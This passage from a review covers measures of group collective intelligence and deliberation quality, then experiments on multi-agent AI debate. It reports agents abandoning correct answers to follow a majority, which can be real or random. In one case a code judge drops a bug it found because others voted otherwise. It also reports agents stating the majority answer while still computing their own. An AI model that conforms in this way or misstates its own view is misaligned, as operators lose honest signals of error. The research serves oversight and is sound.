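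The researcher scores every group on every task, standardizes the scores so that each task contributes one unit of variance, and finds the weighted sum of task scores that captures the most total variance. This sum is the first factor. With five tasks, if every pair has the same correlation r, the first factor captures (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance. That is 20% if the tasks are uncorrelated, the same share that a single task contributes, and 42% if r = 0.28. A group's score on the factor, which Woolley and colleagues call *c*, is the weighted sum of its standardized task scores.

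In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and the first factor, *c*, captured 43% of the variance, against 18% for the second. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The result had a correlation of 0.52 with *c* and 0.18 with the members' average intelligence, and the latter was not statistically significant. A second study with 152 groups of two to five people found a similar factor, and *c* again predicted performance on a later task, an architectural design problem, better than the members' intelligence did.

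Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction, which an operator might be tempted to measure, did not predict *c*. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to have a lower *c*, with a correlation of −0.41 between *c* and the unevenness of speaking turns. *c* doesn't seem to depend on people meeting in person. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* found that it captured 49% of the variance in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that communicated only by text.

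Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and objected that the factor, *c*, explains too little of the performance on many of the tasks. In the first of the original studies, *c* had a correlation of 0.86 with group puzzles but only 0.38 with brainstorming and 0.42 with moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance explained, which is 74% for the puzzles, 14% for brainstorming and 18% for moral reasoning. Even these shares are too high, because each task is itself part of *c*. They also suggested that members' effort and ability could have inflated the correlations. A group that makes little effort will do badly on every task, and its low scores will make the tasks look related.

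Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018) that the data do not support this explanation and that the critics had misread the evidence on individual tasks. Riedl, Kim and colleagues then ran a much larger analysis in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the test battery. How members worked together predicted the factor better than their individual skills did.

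That analysis makes it hard to dismiss the factor as a fluke of small samples, but two of its five authors also wrote the original paper. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that every attempt to reproduce the factor by Woolley and co-authors had succeeded, while every attempt by researchers unconnected with Woolley had failed partly or completely. Across eight samples with 857 groups, it estimated the correlation between *c* and performance on a separate task at 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), half the figure from the checkers game.

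A correlation of that size is modestly useful. If both measures follow bell curves, the group with the higher *c* does better on the separate task in about 58% of randomly chosen pairs of groups, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.52, it would do better in about 67% of pairs.

Even the factor's defenders no longer think it fully describes a group's collective intelligence. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a dataset with the same numbers of studies, people and groups, and found that a model with three factors (collective memory, attention and reasoning) under a general one fits better than the plausible alternatives. Two groups with the same overall score could then be weak in different ways, with one forgetting what its members know and the other reasoning badly from it.

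If the factor *c* is real, it describes a group's general ability across many tasks, so it is a reason to choose one team over another before the work starts. It doesn't describe the quality of a particular discussion, because a group's *c* is the same whether the group reasons well that day or talks itself into a mistake.

### Coding what people say

Political scientists who study parliaments and citizens' assemblies want to score particular discussions, usually on questions without a correct answer. The best-known instrument is the Discourse Quality Index, which dates from 2003. Trained coders read a transcript, pick out every speech that contains a demand (a proposal about what should or should not happen) and score each one on seven codes.

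| Code | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: someone cuts the speaker off | 1: the speaker can speak normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason for the demand | 3: two or more complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: the interests of one group | 2: the common good |
| Respect for the groups affected | 0: no respect | 2: explicit respect |
| Respect for others' demands | 0: no respect | 2: explicit respect |
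| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: takes them up and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a fixed position | 2: offers a proposal that mediates |

Researchers disagree about whether to add the codes together. Suppose one speaker gives two complete justifications but ignores every counterargument, while another takes the counterarguments seriously but gives no reason for the demand. Both get three points across the two codes, though few people would say the speeches were equally good or had the same faults. Adding the codes also gives some of them more weight only because their scales have more steps.

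Adding the codes into a single score makes sense if they rise and fall together, a condition Woolley and colleagues tested for group tasks. There is little reason to expect this of speeches. A politician on camera may well argue at length while treating opponents with contempt, and a committee meeting in private may be courteous but only partly explain its reasons.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as good deliberation. Bächtiger and colleagues (2010) distinguish a strict type, built on rational argument and sincerity, from a broader type that admits rhetoric and storytelling and often relaxes the demand for sincerity. Someone who describes what a benefit cut did to their family might get a low mark for justification under the strict standard, yet make the most useful contribution of the day under the broader one. Readers can't tell from a single total which standard the researcher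 chose. Reporting the codes separately avoids most of these problems, but it means giving up the single number.

The index measures how people argue, however researchers report it. Coders judge whether a speaker links a reason to a demand, but they don't check whether the reason is true. In a medical discussion, an agent could give two complete justifications for the wrong diagnosis, thank its colleagues for their objections, and get full marks on most of the items in the table.

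### Comparing reasons with preferences

The Deliberative Reason Index is based on people's views, not their speeches. In *Deliberative reason index*, Niemeyer and Veri (2022) treat reasoning as a property of the group and ask whether any two members' policy preferences differ about as much as their views of the issue do, as they should.

Researchers calculate the index from a survey, usually given before and after the discussion. Each participant rates a list of considerations, such as "the road would bring jobs" or "the forest matters for its own sake", and ranks a list of policy options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between the two people's ratings and another between their rankings. Each pair is a point on a graph, with the first correlation on one axis and the second on the other. A pair whose agreement on reasons matches its agreement on policies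 lies on the diagonal. The index averages the distances from the diagonal over all pairs, then rescales the average so that higher values mean more consistency and the maximum is one.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chen rank five options for a road through a forest. Their ratings of the considerations stay the same, but Ben changes his ranking after the discussion. The gap in the table is the difference between the two correlations, and the distance from the diagonal is proportional to this gap.

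| Pair | Considerations | Preferences before | Gap before | Preferences after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ana and Chen | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Chen | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |

Before the discussion, Ben and Chen wanted similar things although they saw the issue differently. Perhaps Ben had not noticed that an option he favoured would destroy what he cares about. Once he changes his ranking, the average gap falls from 0.4 to about 0.07, so the index rises. Agreement about the road falls at the same time, with the average correlation between rankings dropping from 0.33 to 0.07, so this discussion would count as a failure on an agreement score. The index's main attraction is that it is better suited to questions on which reasonable people differ.

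Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, applied the index to 19 forums and found that it rose in the vast majority of them. This is decent evidence that organised discussion tends to bring people's preferences into line with their reasons. It is less clear which features of a forum produce the rise. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, which extends the set to 22 cases, notes that voting procedures and group-building activities were strongly related in the earlier data, so their effects are hard to separate.

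The index can be high even when deliberation has failed in one of several ways. If everyone believes a false report that the forest contains no protected species, their preferences can follow perfectly from their considerations and still rest on a mistake. The survey's writers choose which considerations to include, and a decisive one that they leave out cannot affect the result. Ben could also have kept his ranking and adjusted his stated reasons to fit it. The index would have risen just as much, though most people would call that rationalisation.

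Some pairs also lie near the diagonal for uninteresting reasons. Two people who answer long lists at random will have correlations near zero on both, so the gap will be small. *Package {deliberr}*, the manual for software that calculates the index, includes permutation tests, which shuffle the data many times to show what values would arise by chance. These tests can rule out noise, but not the opposite case, in which everyone gives the same answers to everything. Each correlation is then one, every gap is zero and the index is at its maximum, even if the group had no discussion.

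### From people to copies of one model

That last case is unusual among people but could easily occur among AI agents, because copies of one model may answer both parts of the survey in nearly the same way before they exchange any messages. Researchers have already applied the index to language models. For a group of copies, its value after a discussion means little unless it is compared with their value before the discussion.

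The same problem affects averages and votes. People share errors too. In the Zurich experiment, the geometric mean of the first guesses was too low on all six questions. If n estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. For 40 members and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 14 independent estimates. For a correlation of 0.5, it is about two, and adding more copies will never raise it above two. For a given model and task, ρ has to be measured on questions with known answers, and it will probably be higher for copies, which share their training, than for people or a mix of different models.

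Shared training also weakens the mechanism behind the gains that Becker and colleagues found. Their decentralised groups improved because the members who knew more changed their answers less. Among copies with the same instructions and documents, no agent knows more than another, so one that keeps its answer may do so by chance or because its assigned role calls for stubbornness. Giving the agents different documents or tools could restore differences in knowledge, but a designer would have to test whether the better-informed agents then changed their answers less.

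The collective intelligence factor depends on differences between groups, and groups of identical copies differ very little. A designer could still calculate a factor across many combinations of models and protocols, which might help in choosing a combination. Discourse Quality Index codes also vary little, since current models routinely give reasons and acknowledge objections. If nearly every message gets high marks, the marks can't separate sound discussions from flawed ones.

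Other lessons apply more directly to AI agents. The averaging models imply that two networks can converge equally but differ in accuracy, so this finding does not depend on human psychology. The experiments are also easy to copy. An operator can give questions with known answers to one set of agents that read one another's output and to a second set that only reconsider their own answers. The difference between the two sets shows what the exchange contributed, which is easier to establish with software than it was with student participants.

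## Experiments on agreement among AI agents

With AI agents, researchers can record every vote, repeat a question under different conditions and check the results against an answer key. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the agreement rate predicts errors equally well before and after a discussion. In their medical protocol, three agents vote, read a coordinator's summary of all three analyses, and vote again. They ran it on 1,272 questions for the US medical licensing exam and 2,000 from a Vietnamese benchmark, using three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

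### Votes before and after one consultation

In all six combinations of model and question set, consultation made the agents unanimous more often and made their unanimous answers less accurate. It also lowered the agreement rate's AUROC for detecting wrong final answers almost to the chance level of 50. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model and questions | Unanimous before | Unanimous after | Right when unanimous, before | Right when unanimous, after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
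|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, US | 81.2% | 96.8% | 89.9% | 84.5% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, US | 90.3% | 96.1% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 67.8 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, US | 55.8% | 83.7% | 79.9% | 70.9% | 66.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, Vietnamese | 72.3% | 94.9% | 79.8% | 72.7% | 65.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Vietnamese | 79.4% | 90.8% | 76.0% | 71.7% | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Vietnamese | 40.6% | 65.1% | 64.3% | 53.7% | 62.1 | 56.1 |

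The Qwen3-32B group's final answers to the US questions were wrong 16.7% of the time. Suppose an operator wants to answer 80% of these questions and refer the rest to a clinician. Ranking the questions by the first votes cuts the error rate among those answered to 10.2%, while ranking them by the second votes cuts it only to 15.5%. By the second vote the agents are unanimous on nearly every question, so the operator has to pick at random among tied questions.

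Wrong consensus became more common too. For Qwen3-32B it rose from 8.2% to 15.0% of all US questions, and for the smallest model from 11.2% to 24.3%. The groups gained little accuracy, since in every combination their final answers scored within 1.2 points of a majority vote on the first answers.

A unanimous second vote is much less reliable when the first vote was split. On the US questions, groups that were unanimous in the second vote gave the right answer in 81–94% of cases when their first votes had also been unanimous, but in only 58–63% when the first votes had split two to one, as when a group went from B, B, D to B, B, B. On the Vietnamese questions, the figures were 67–80% and 42–51%.

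### Who gives in

One objection is that the fall in AUROC is merely an effect of ties. On this view, no score can rank well when it is at its maximum 97% of the time, so any discussion that ended in agreement would produce the same fall.

Nguyen and colleagues answered this with a simulation. They kept all the recorded votes except the second votes on questions that had first split two to one, and simulated those 200 times under three rules for whether the lone dissenter gave in. Under the first rule, dissenters gave in as often as they had in the experiment, and the AUROC was within 1.6 points of the observed value. Under the second, every dissenter was equally likely to give in, whether right or wrong, and the AUROC was 54–57. Under the third, only wrong dissenters gave in, often enough to bring unanimity to about the same level, and the AUROC was 61–68, close to its value before consultation.

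The Qwen3-32B figures show why the last rule makes such a difference. Of every 100 US questions that split two to one, the majority was right on about 60, the dissenter on 28 and nobody on 12. Dissenters adopted the majority's answer 72% of the time when they were right and 76% when they were wrong. So about 20 right dissenters and 55 wrong ones gave in, which made 75 questions unanimous. If wrong dissenters give in equally often whether or not the majority is right, the majority is right on about 46 of those 75, or 61%. That is close to the original 60%, so the dissenter's giving in gives the operator almost no information about whether the majority is right.

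Now suppose that every wrong dissenter gives in and no right one does. Then 72 questions become unanimous, and the majority is right on 60 of them, or 83%. The 28 that stay split all have a wrong majority, so a split would be a very good reason to call a clinician. Agents can converge without making the score unreliable, provided most of those who give in were wrong. In the experiment, right dissenters gave in 59–72% of the time across the six combinations and wrong ones 63–78%, a difference much too small to keep the score reliable.

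The AUROC on the Vietnamese questions still fell with either of two changes to the protocol. It fell from 63.3 to 55.3 when the agents read one another's full analyses instead of the summary, and from 68.1 to 57.4 when the three agents were three different models. Most of the added agreement in the mixed group came from its weakest member, Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose from 47.5% to 63.1% while that of the two larger models barely changed. Like the students in Zurich, Llama learned something from the others, but the group's answer did not improve.

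### The case for agreement between independent answers

The same study also has the best evidence for agreement as a score. Nguyen and colleagues ran each model five times on every question and took the most common answer. Agreement among the five runs detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 66–78, the highest of any agreement score in all six combinations. The five runs were also more accurate than the consultation on the US questions, by about one to four points, and used fewer tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). Some of their advantage over the three first votes may come from a sampling setting that made the runs more varied. Comparing one direct answer from Qwen3-32B with one from Llama-3.3-70B takes only two model calls, and it still reached an AUROC of 63–70 on the US questions.

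An operator can use agreement among the first answers to decide when agents should consult. One system that consults only when the first three votes are not unanimous came within 0.4 points of the full protocol's accuracy and needed 4.5–7 calls per question instead of nine. Another version consults only when fewer than four of five independent runs agree. On the US questions, it consulted in 5–29% of cases and was 1.2–4.2 points more accurate than a system that always consulted.

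A defender of agreement scores can reasonably conclude that the measure is fine but people read it at the wrong time. This seems right for screening. When the system already collects first votes, using them takes no extra work, and they put the doubtful questions nearer the top of the reviewer's list.

Certification is harder to defend, even when it is based on first votes. When Llama-3.3-70B's first votes were unanimous, the answer was wrong 6% of the time on the US questions and 24% on the Vietnamese ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 20% and 36%. An operator who checked the 70B model on US questions and then accepted its unanimous answers on Vietnamese ones would have let through errors at four times the expected rate. Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be competent as well as independent, and having agents answer separately does not make them competent.

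### Instability, conformity and persuasion

The votes in the medical study show that agents moved towards the majority, but they don't show how many would have moved anyway. An agent may change its answer just because someone asks it to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated this instability from the influence of other agents. Five agents built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each agent then answered those questions again under three conditions, starting each time from the same first answer. It saw nothing from the other agents in the first condition, only their answers in the second, and their answers with reasons in the third.

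The analysis covers 1,040 questions, which give 5,200 agent-question pairs. In 37% of these pairs, the agent changed its answer without seeing anything from the others. In 29.3% of the remaining pairs, the agent adopted another agent's answer after seeing only the others' answers, which is conformity in the strict sense. In a further 487 pairs, the agent changed its answer only after it also saw reasons. The table shows the effect of each kind of change.

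| What it took to change the answer | Pairs | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| The other agents' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Their reasons as well | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

When agents changed their answers only in response to reasons, the changes did slightly more harm than good. This is weak evidence, because neither reconsidering nor seeing the others' votes had changed these agents' answers, so their questions may be unusual. Still, an operator can't assume that a change of mind is sound merely because an argument produced it.

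The raw counts also make peer influence look somewhat worse than it is. About half of the agents that kept a wrong answer had no colleague with the right one, so nobody could have corrected them. Hao and colleagues then compared only agents whose colleagues' answers could have corrected or misled them, and adjusted for how many others shared the agent's first answer. After seeing the others' answers, 33% of the wrong agents moved to the right answer and 24% of the right agents moved to a wrong one. The GPT-4o agents were thus somewhat selective about whom they followed.

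This selectivity helped individual agents more than the group. On the disagreement questions, agents that saw reasons were right 45.9% of the time, compared with 42.2% for agents that only reconsidered. But the majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, exchanging reasons changed the group's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107.

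### How quickly disagreement disappears

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) tested a more varied group of seven models from seven providers, including Claude Haiku, Qwen3-max and Kimi-K2.6. The models judged whether programs were correct, and Shu checked their verdicts by running each program against a full set of tests. The models voted blind, then went through three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasons. On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%.

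Shu repeated the first exchange under several other conditions. The panel was unanimous on the following shares of the 280 programs that had usable verdicts in all of these conditions.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the blind first vote) | 43.2% |
| A request for a second look, nothing about the others | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
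| The others' real verdicts without reasons | about 90% |
| The others' real verdicts with reasons | about 94% |

About four fifths of the rise in unanimity occurred with no communication. Seeing colleagues' real verdicts added most of the rest, and seeing their reasons added only 4.3 points. The experiment didn't fully test persuasion, because the judges saw at most 400 characters of each colleague's reasoning. Still, an operator who sees a group go from 43% to 94% unanimity would be wrong to credit the discussion with the increase.

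The other judges affected the direction of the changes more than their number. In the debate, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved towards the displayed majority. When that majority was random, 89.5% still did. One judge correctly found a bug, then abandoned the finding and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". The judge presented this as a reason, but it was based only on the vote count, not on the code.

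Shu also draws attention to the errors. In the blind vote, the panel was wrong on 24 of the 291 programs, and 16 of those votes were split. After three rounds of debate it was wrong on 22, all of them unanimous. Losing the split votes took away little warning of error, because most of the blind votes were split and, by these counts, the panel was wrong on about 9% of them, compared with 7% of the unanimous ones.

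The size of the split was more informative. Across all 600 programs, the blind majority was right on 65.3% of four-to-three votes and 85.5% of the others. Most of the four-to-three cases dropped out of the later analysis because at least one judge, usually the same one, gave a response that Shu's code could not read as a verdict. The remaining 291 programs were easier than average, so they probably understate how much information a debate destroys.

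Debate also leaves fewer close votes, which limits what a later check can do. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests on the program, trying each of the seven judges in turn. Changing one vote out of seven can reverse only a four-to-three majority. Before the debate, the replacement changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 trials, each time for the better. After one round of debate, it changed none. A designer therefore has to either add outside evidence as a vote before the agents talk or let it overrule them.

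### Debate against working alone

A fair test of debate compares it with agents that revise their answers alone, since a second look may already produce much of the agreement. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made this comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*, using groups of ten identical agents over three rounds. They tested three small models on hard arithmetic problems and on university-level questions in subjects such as physics and logic. As a further control, they gave the agents reasoning about unrelated problems to see whether a longer prompt alone made a difference.

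For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, debate raised the agreement rate on both tasks. On the university-level questions, for example, Qwen's agreement rate was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after working alone, but its accuracy was lower after debate (60.7% compared with 66.7%). Debating groups were less accurate than groups whose agents worked alone for all three models on both tasks, though Llama's gaps were small enough to be chance. On arithmetic, Qwen was more accurate after reading about unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading other agents' work on the same problem (58.8%). Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens.

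Unlike the Qwen agents, agents using the third model, Ministral-3-8B, agreed less as their accuracy on arithmetic fell. An agent with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others. The group's accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 48.3% for agents working alone, and the agreement rate fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. An operator watching agreement would have noticed a problem with this group, but would have mistaken the Qwen agents' failure for success because they agreed more while being right less often.

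### Public answers and private ones

An operator sees what agents state. Social psychologists distinguish public compliance from private acceptance in people. Two recent studies look for a similar gap in AI agents, one by asking them in private and the other by examining their internal activity.

In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents 480 workplace decisions, such as whether to approve a transaction or send it for review. Each agent first decided in private. It then read comments, attributed to colleagues, that hinted at one wrong option without recommending it, and decided again in public. Accuracy fell for all nine models, by 13 to 48 percentage points. For Gemini-3.5-Flash, a 2026 model from Google, it fell from 77.6% to 61.2%. In 15.4% of the decisions, at least three of the four Gemini agents were right in private but at most one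 was right in public.

When the Gemini-3.5-Flash agents were asked what the others had privately decided, their answers differed from the actual private majority 77% of the time. Open recommendations reduced accuracy to 65.5%, slightly less of a drop than hints caused, and neutral comments had very little effect. When the agents learned the real private votes, 94.6% of those that had abandoned a right answer returned to it. Accuracy rose to 78.2%, about what it had been in private, so the disclosure undid the harm but did not improve on the agents' private answers.

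The agents in this experiment did not talk to each other. Sheshanarayana and colleagues wrote the comments to always point to a wrong option, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of how often real discussions go wrong. The experiment does show, as the medical study did, that the private votes can hold information that the public votes have lost, this time with a more recent commercial model.

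*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examines models' internal states using questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", a model has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid, and nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. Three scripted colleagues then all claim that the answer is Rome. As the model begins its second answer, Ni and Zou translate the numbers inside it into a ranking of the words it is ready to produce. They record how often the original middle step, such as Spain, is among the top 100 words, and subtract the same figure for an unrelated control word.

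A score of zero means the middle step was no more present than the control. Among agents that gave in, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers hid the agent's own first answer from it, all four models scored between 0.25 and 0.43. These agents were stating the majority's answer while still computing a step towards their own.

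A model can represent a premise without believing anything, so Ni and Zou avoid saying that such agents secretly disagree. The model may also just be recomputing the middle step from the question. Artificially strengthening that step brought some agents back to their original answer in the two Qwen models, but not in Gemma or Llama. The method covers only facts the model has already learned, which make up between 3% and 9% of the collection.

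The internal reading also does not give the operator a better vote. When three copies of each model debated freely, Ni and Zou also took a majority vote over the answers that ranked highest inside the agents. After the first round of discussion, this vote was less accurate than the vote over stated answers for all four models. The internal reading may be useful for finding agents that went along with the others, but it cannot be used to tell which agents were right.

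### One answer for different reasons

Even agents that never gave in may agree less than their votes suggest. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One attributes the drug's effect to stimulating a receptor in the heart, another to blocking a different receptor, and the third to inhibiting an enzyme. The recommendation is correct, but at least two of the explanations are wrong. A doctor who relied on a wrong explanation for the next decision could make a serious mistake.

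To measure this, Wang and Yang split each agent's reasoning into steps and match each step with the most similar step from every other agent that gave the same answer. Software estimates how close the matched steps are in meaning and whether they contradict each other. When Qwen 2.5 72B agents worked on a set of open-ended medical reasoning problems, one round of debate made them contradict one another less but also made their reasoning less similar. The share of contradictory matches fell from 14.4% to 5.4%, and average similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.769. Debate barely changed a combined measure of alignment on US exam questions. On the open-ended problems, its effect on that measure was modest for Qwen and large for Llama 3.3 70B.

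The fall in contradictions is uncertain. The contradiction rate covers only questions on which at least two agents agree, and about one question in seven no longer qualified after the debate. If each of those counted as fully contradictory, the rate would have risen. The similarity measure is also rough, with a correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings of medically trained readers.

Agents that reach the same answer by different reasoning may still be deliberating well. For each of two question sets, Wang and Yang sorted the 50 right answers with the least aligned reasoning. On the exam questions, 23 cases involved different but compatible reasons, two involved conflicting facts, and in 11 an agent had adopted the majority's answer without any reasoning. On the other set, the counts were 18, one and 15. Many of the cases with compatible reasons may be healthy, since two doctors who reach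 a diagnosis from different symptoms give a patient more assurance than two who rely on the same one. The atropine example shows that something can go wrong even when agents share an answer, but these counts suggest that outright conflict is rare. Adopting the majority's answer without reasoning is a more common weakness and is easier to detect.

### Differences between models and tasks

Models vary widely in how often they change their answers. In Shu's panel, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing the others' verdicts, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. Ranked by how often they changed, the seven judges were in nearly the same order when the verdicts they saw were random, so some seem to be more changeable whatever they read. Hao and colleagues found that, on the same kind of question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when asked to reconsider and Qwen3-Plus changed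 74%. A given rise in agreement therefore means different things for different models.

Small changes to the protocol also affect how often agents change their answers or conform. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when they asked it to reconsider. In Ni and Zou's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B conformed to its scripted peers on 8% of the questions when it could see its own first answer and on 89% when it could not. An operator who shortens the prompt by dropping earlier answers could therefore change how informative unanimity is, even with the same model.

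Debate does not always produce agreement. In Wang and Yang's study, the share of US exam questions on which no two agents gave the same answer rose from 0.4% to 15.2% after one round of debate. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that unanimity increased on questions from the same source. The two studies used different models and prompts, and neither explains why the results differed.

Many of these experiments used open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, and none used the most capable models available in late 2026. The closest to those were Shu's panel and the Gemini models, which showed the same broad pattern. More capable models might well be better at telling a good objection from a popular one, but *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) reports that accuracy can fall during a debate even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Stronger models also tend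 to be unanimous from the start, as Llama-3.3-70B was on 90% of the US questions, which leaves fewer disagreements to learn from.

The tasks are also narrow. Nearly all have a small set of possible answers and an answer key, which the researchers needed to count errors, and none of the experiments covers open questions of policy or ethics. Shu found a similar drop in disagreement on mathematics problems. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, and cases of wrong consensus rose from one to seven out of 141.

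For a new model, the simulation by Nguyen and colleagues suggests first measuring how often right and wrong dissenters give in. To do this, the operator needs a few hundred questions with known answers on which the agents' first votes split. If wrong dissenters give in much more often, agreement after the discussion keeps some of its value. If the two rates are close, as they were in all six medical combinations, the first votes are the ones to use.

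## Experiments on diversity scores

First votes are most informative when the agents tend to make different mistakes, and designers use diversity scores to check how much a group's agents differ. Researchers measure diversity in at least five ways: by the words agents use, the sides they take, their answers to a survey, the overlap between their mistakes, and the information they provide only in combination. A group can be diverse by one of these measures and uniform by another, so a claim that a group is diverse means little unless it specifies the formula used.

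### Words and stances

A word-overlap score compares vocabularies. For two texts, it is

word diversity = 1 − (words in both texts ÷ words in either text)

and a group's score is the average over all pairs of agents. Stance entropy ignores the wording and uses only p, the share of agents on each side of a question:

stance entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

On a yes-or-no question, the Shannon entropy of the agents' answers is zero when they all agree, 0.81 bits when four agents split three to one, and one bit when they split evenly.

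The two scores can rank the same texts in opposite orders. Suppose agent A writes "The council should close the bridge", B writes "The council should not close the bridge", and C writes "Shut that crossing, its deck has rotted".

| Pair | Words in both | Words in either | Word diversity | Stance entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 6 | 0.17 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

An operator who used word diversity to catch premature agreement would flag A and B because they use almost the same words, even though they disagree completely. The operator would miss the agreement between A and C because they have no words in common.

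Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, found a similar mismatch in real debates. Over two rounds, three small models forecast how world events would affect US inflation. In one version, a judge model also ranked the agents and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second round. The forecasts converged much more with this rule than without it, by 0.29 on a scale from zero to one, but word diversity differed by only 0.001.

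Word diversity was highest when the agents never saw one another's messages, 0.05 to 0.08 above the three debate formats. The score therefore tracked whether agents had read each other's messages, perhaps because they borrow vocabulary from what they read. It may be unrelated to quality. Zargari Marandi warns that a higher score is "not necessarily better task performance", and none of the study's three main metrics compares the forecasts with actual inflation.

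### Stances and surviving facts

Falling stance entropy would be a useful warning if agents lost evidence whenever they converged. *The Deliberative Illusion* measured convergence and loss of evidence separately on 1,754 yes-or-no issues drawn from moral dilemmas on Reddit and from news articles. GPT-5 split the background of each issue into short facts and marked as critical those that could change the judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned side, wrote an opinion, and revised it over three rounds after reading other agents' opinions.

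In groups of GPT-4.1 agents, stance entropy fell from round to round. Groups built on all three models also lost facts. The table gives the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds in which each agent read what all the others wrote.

| Model | Reddit dilemmas | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

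Discussion caused much of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents working alone revised their opinions on the news issues, the share fell by 19 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 68 points in a full discussion. The protocol probably made this worse, because in later rounds the agents saw only the previous opinions and not the original facts. Once every agent had left out a fact, it was lost. Agents that keep their documents in view might lose fewer facts.

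Stance entropy can't reliably stand in for the survival of facts, even though both fell together in the results so far. When the researchers instructed the agents to be stubborn, stance entropy stayed much higher than it had without the instruction, but the share of surviving facts hardly changed. A group can therefore keep disagreeing and still lose the evidence that the disagreement was about.

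Using different models may help less than it first appears. A group that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical news facts, compared with 35.7% for a group of three GPT versions. But groups that used only Gemini or only Qwen kept more than the mixed group, and single-model groups of the three models averaged about 56%. Most of the mixed group's advantage may come from including Gemini and Qwen, which leave out fewer facts.

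The study's second measure of fact survival is harder to interpret. For each agent, it divides the number of original facts that the agent still mentions by the number of facts in either its original set or its latest opinion. An agent that kept all four of its facts and learned four more from colleagues would score only 0.5. The large drops on this measure, which range from 0.61 to 0.85, therefore reflect both forgetting and learning, so the group-level shares in the table are better evidence.

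### Distance between survey answers

When agents answer a survey, their diversity can be the average distance between their answers. Each answer is first standardised, which means expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. The distance between two agents is then

distance = √(sum of squared differences between their answers)

If one agent's answers to three questions are 1, 0 and −1 and another's are 0, 2 and 1, the differences are 1, 2 and 2 and the distance is √9, or 3. With twice as many questions and the same pattern of differences, the distance would be √18, or about 4.2, so scores are only comparable between groups that answer the same survey.

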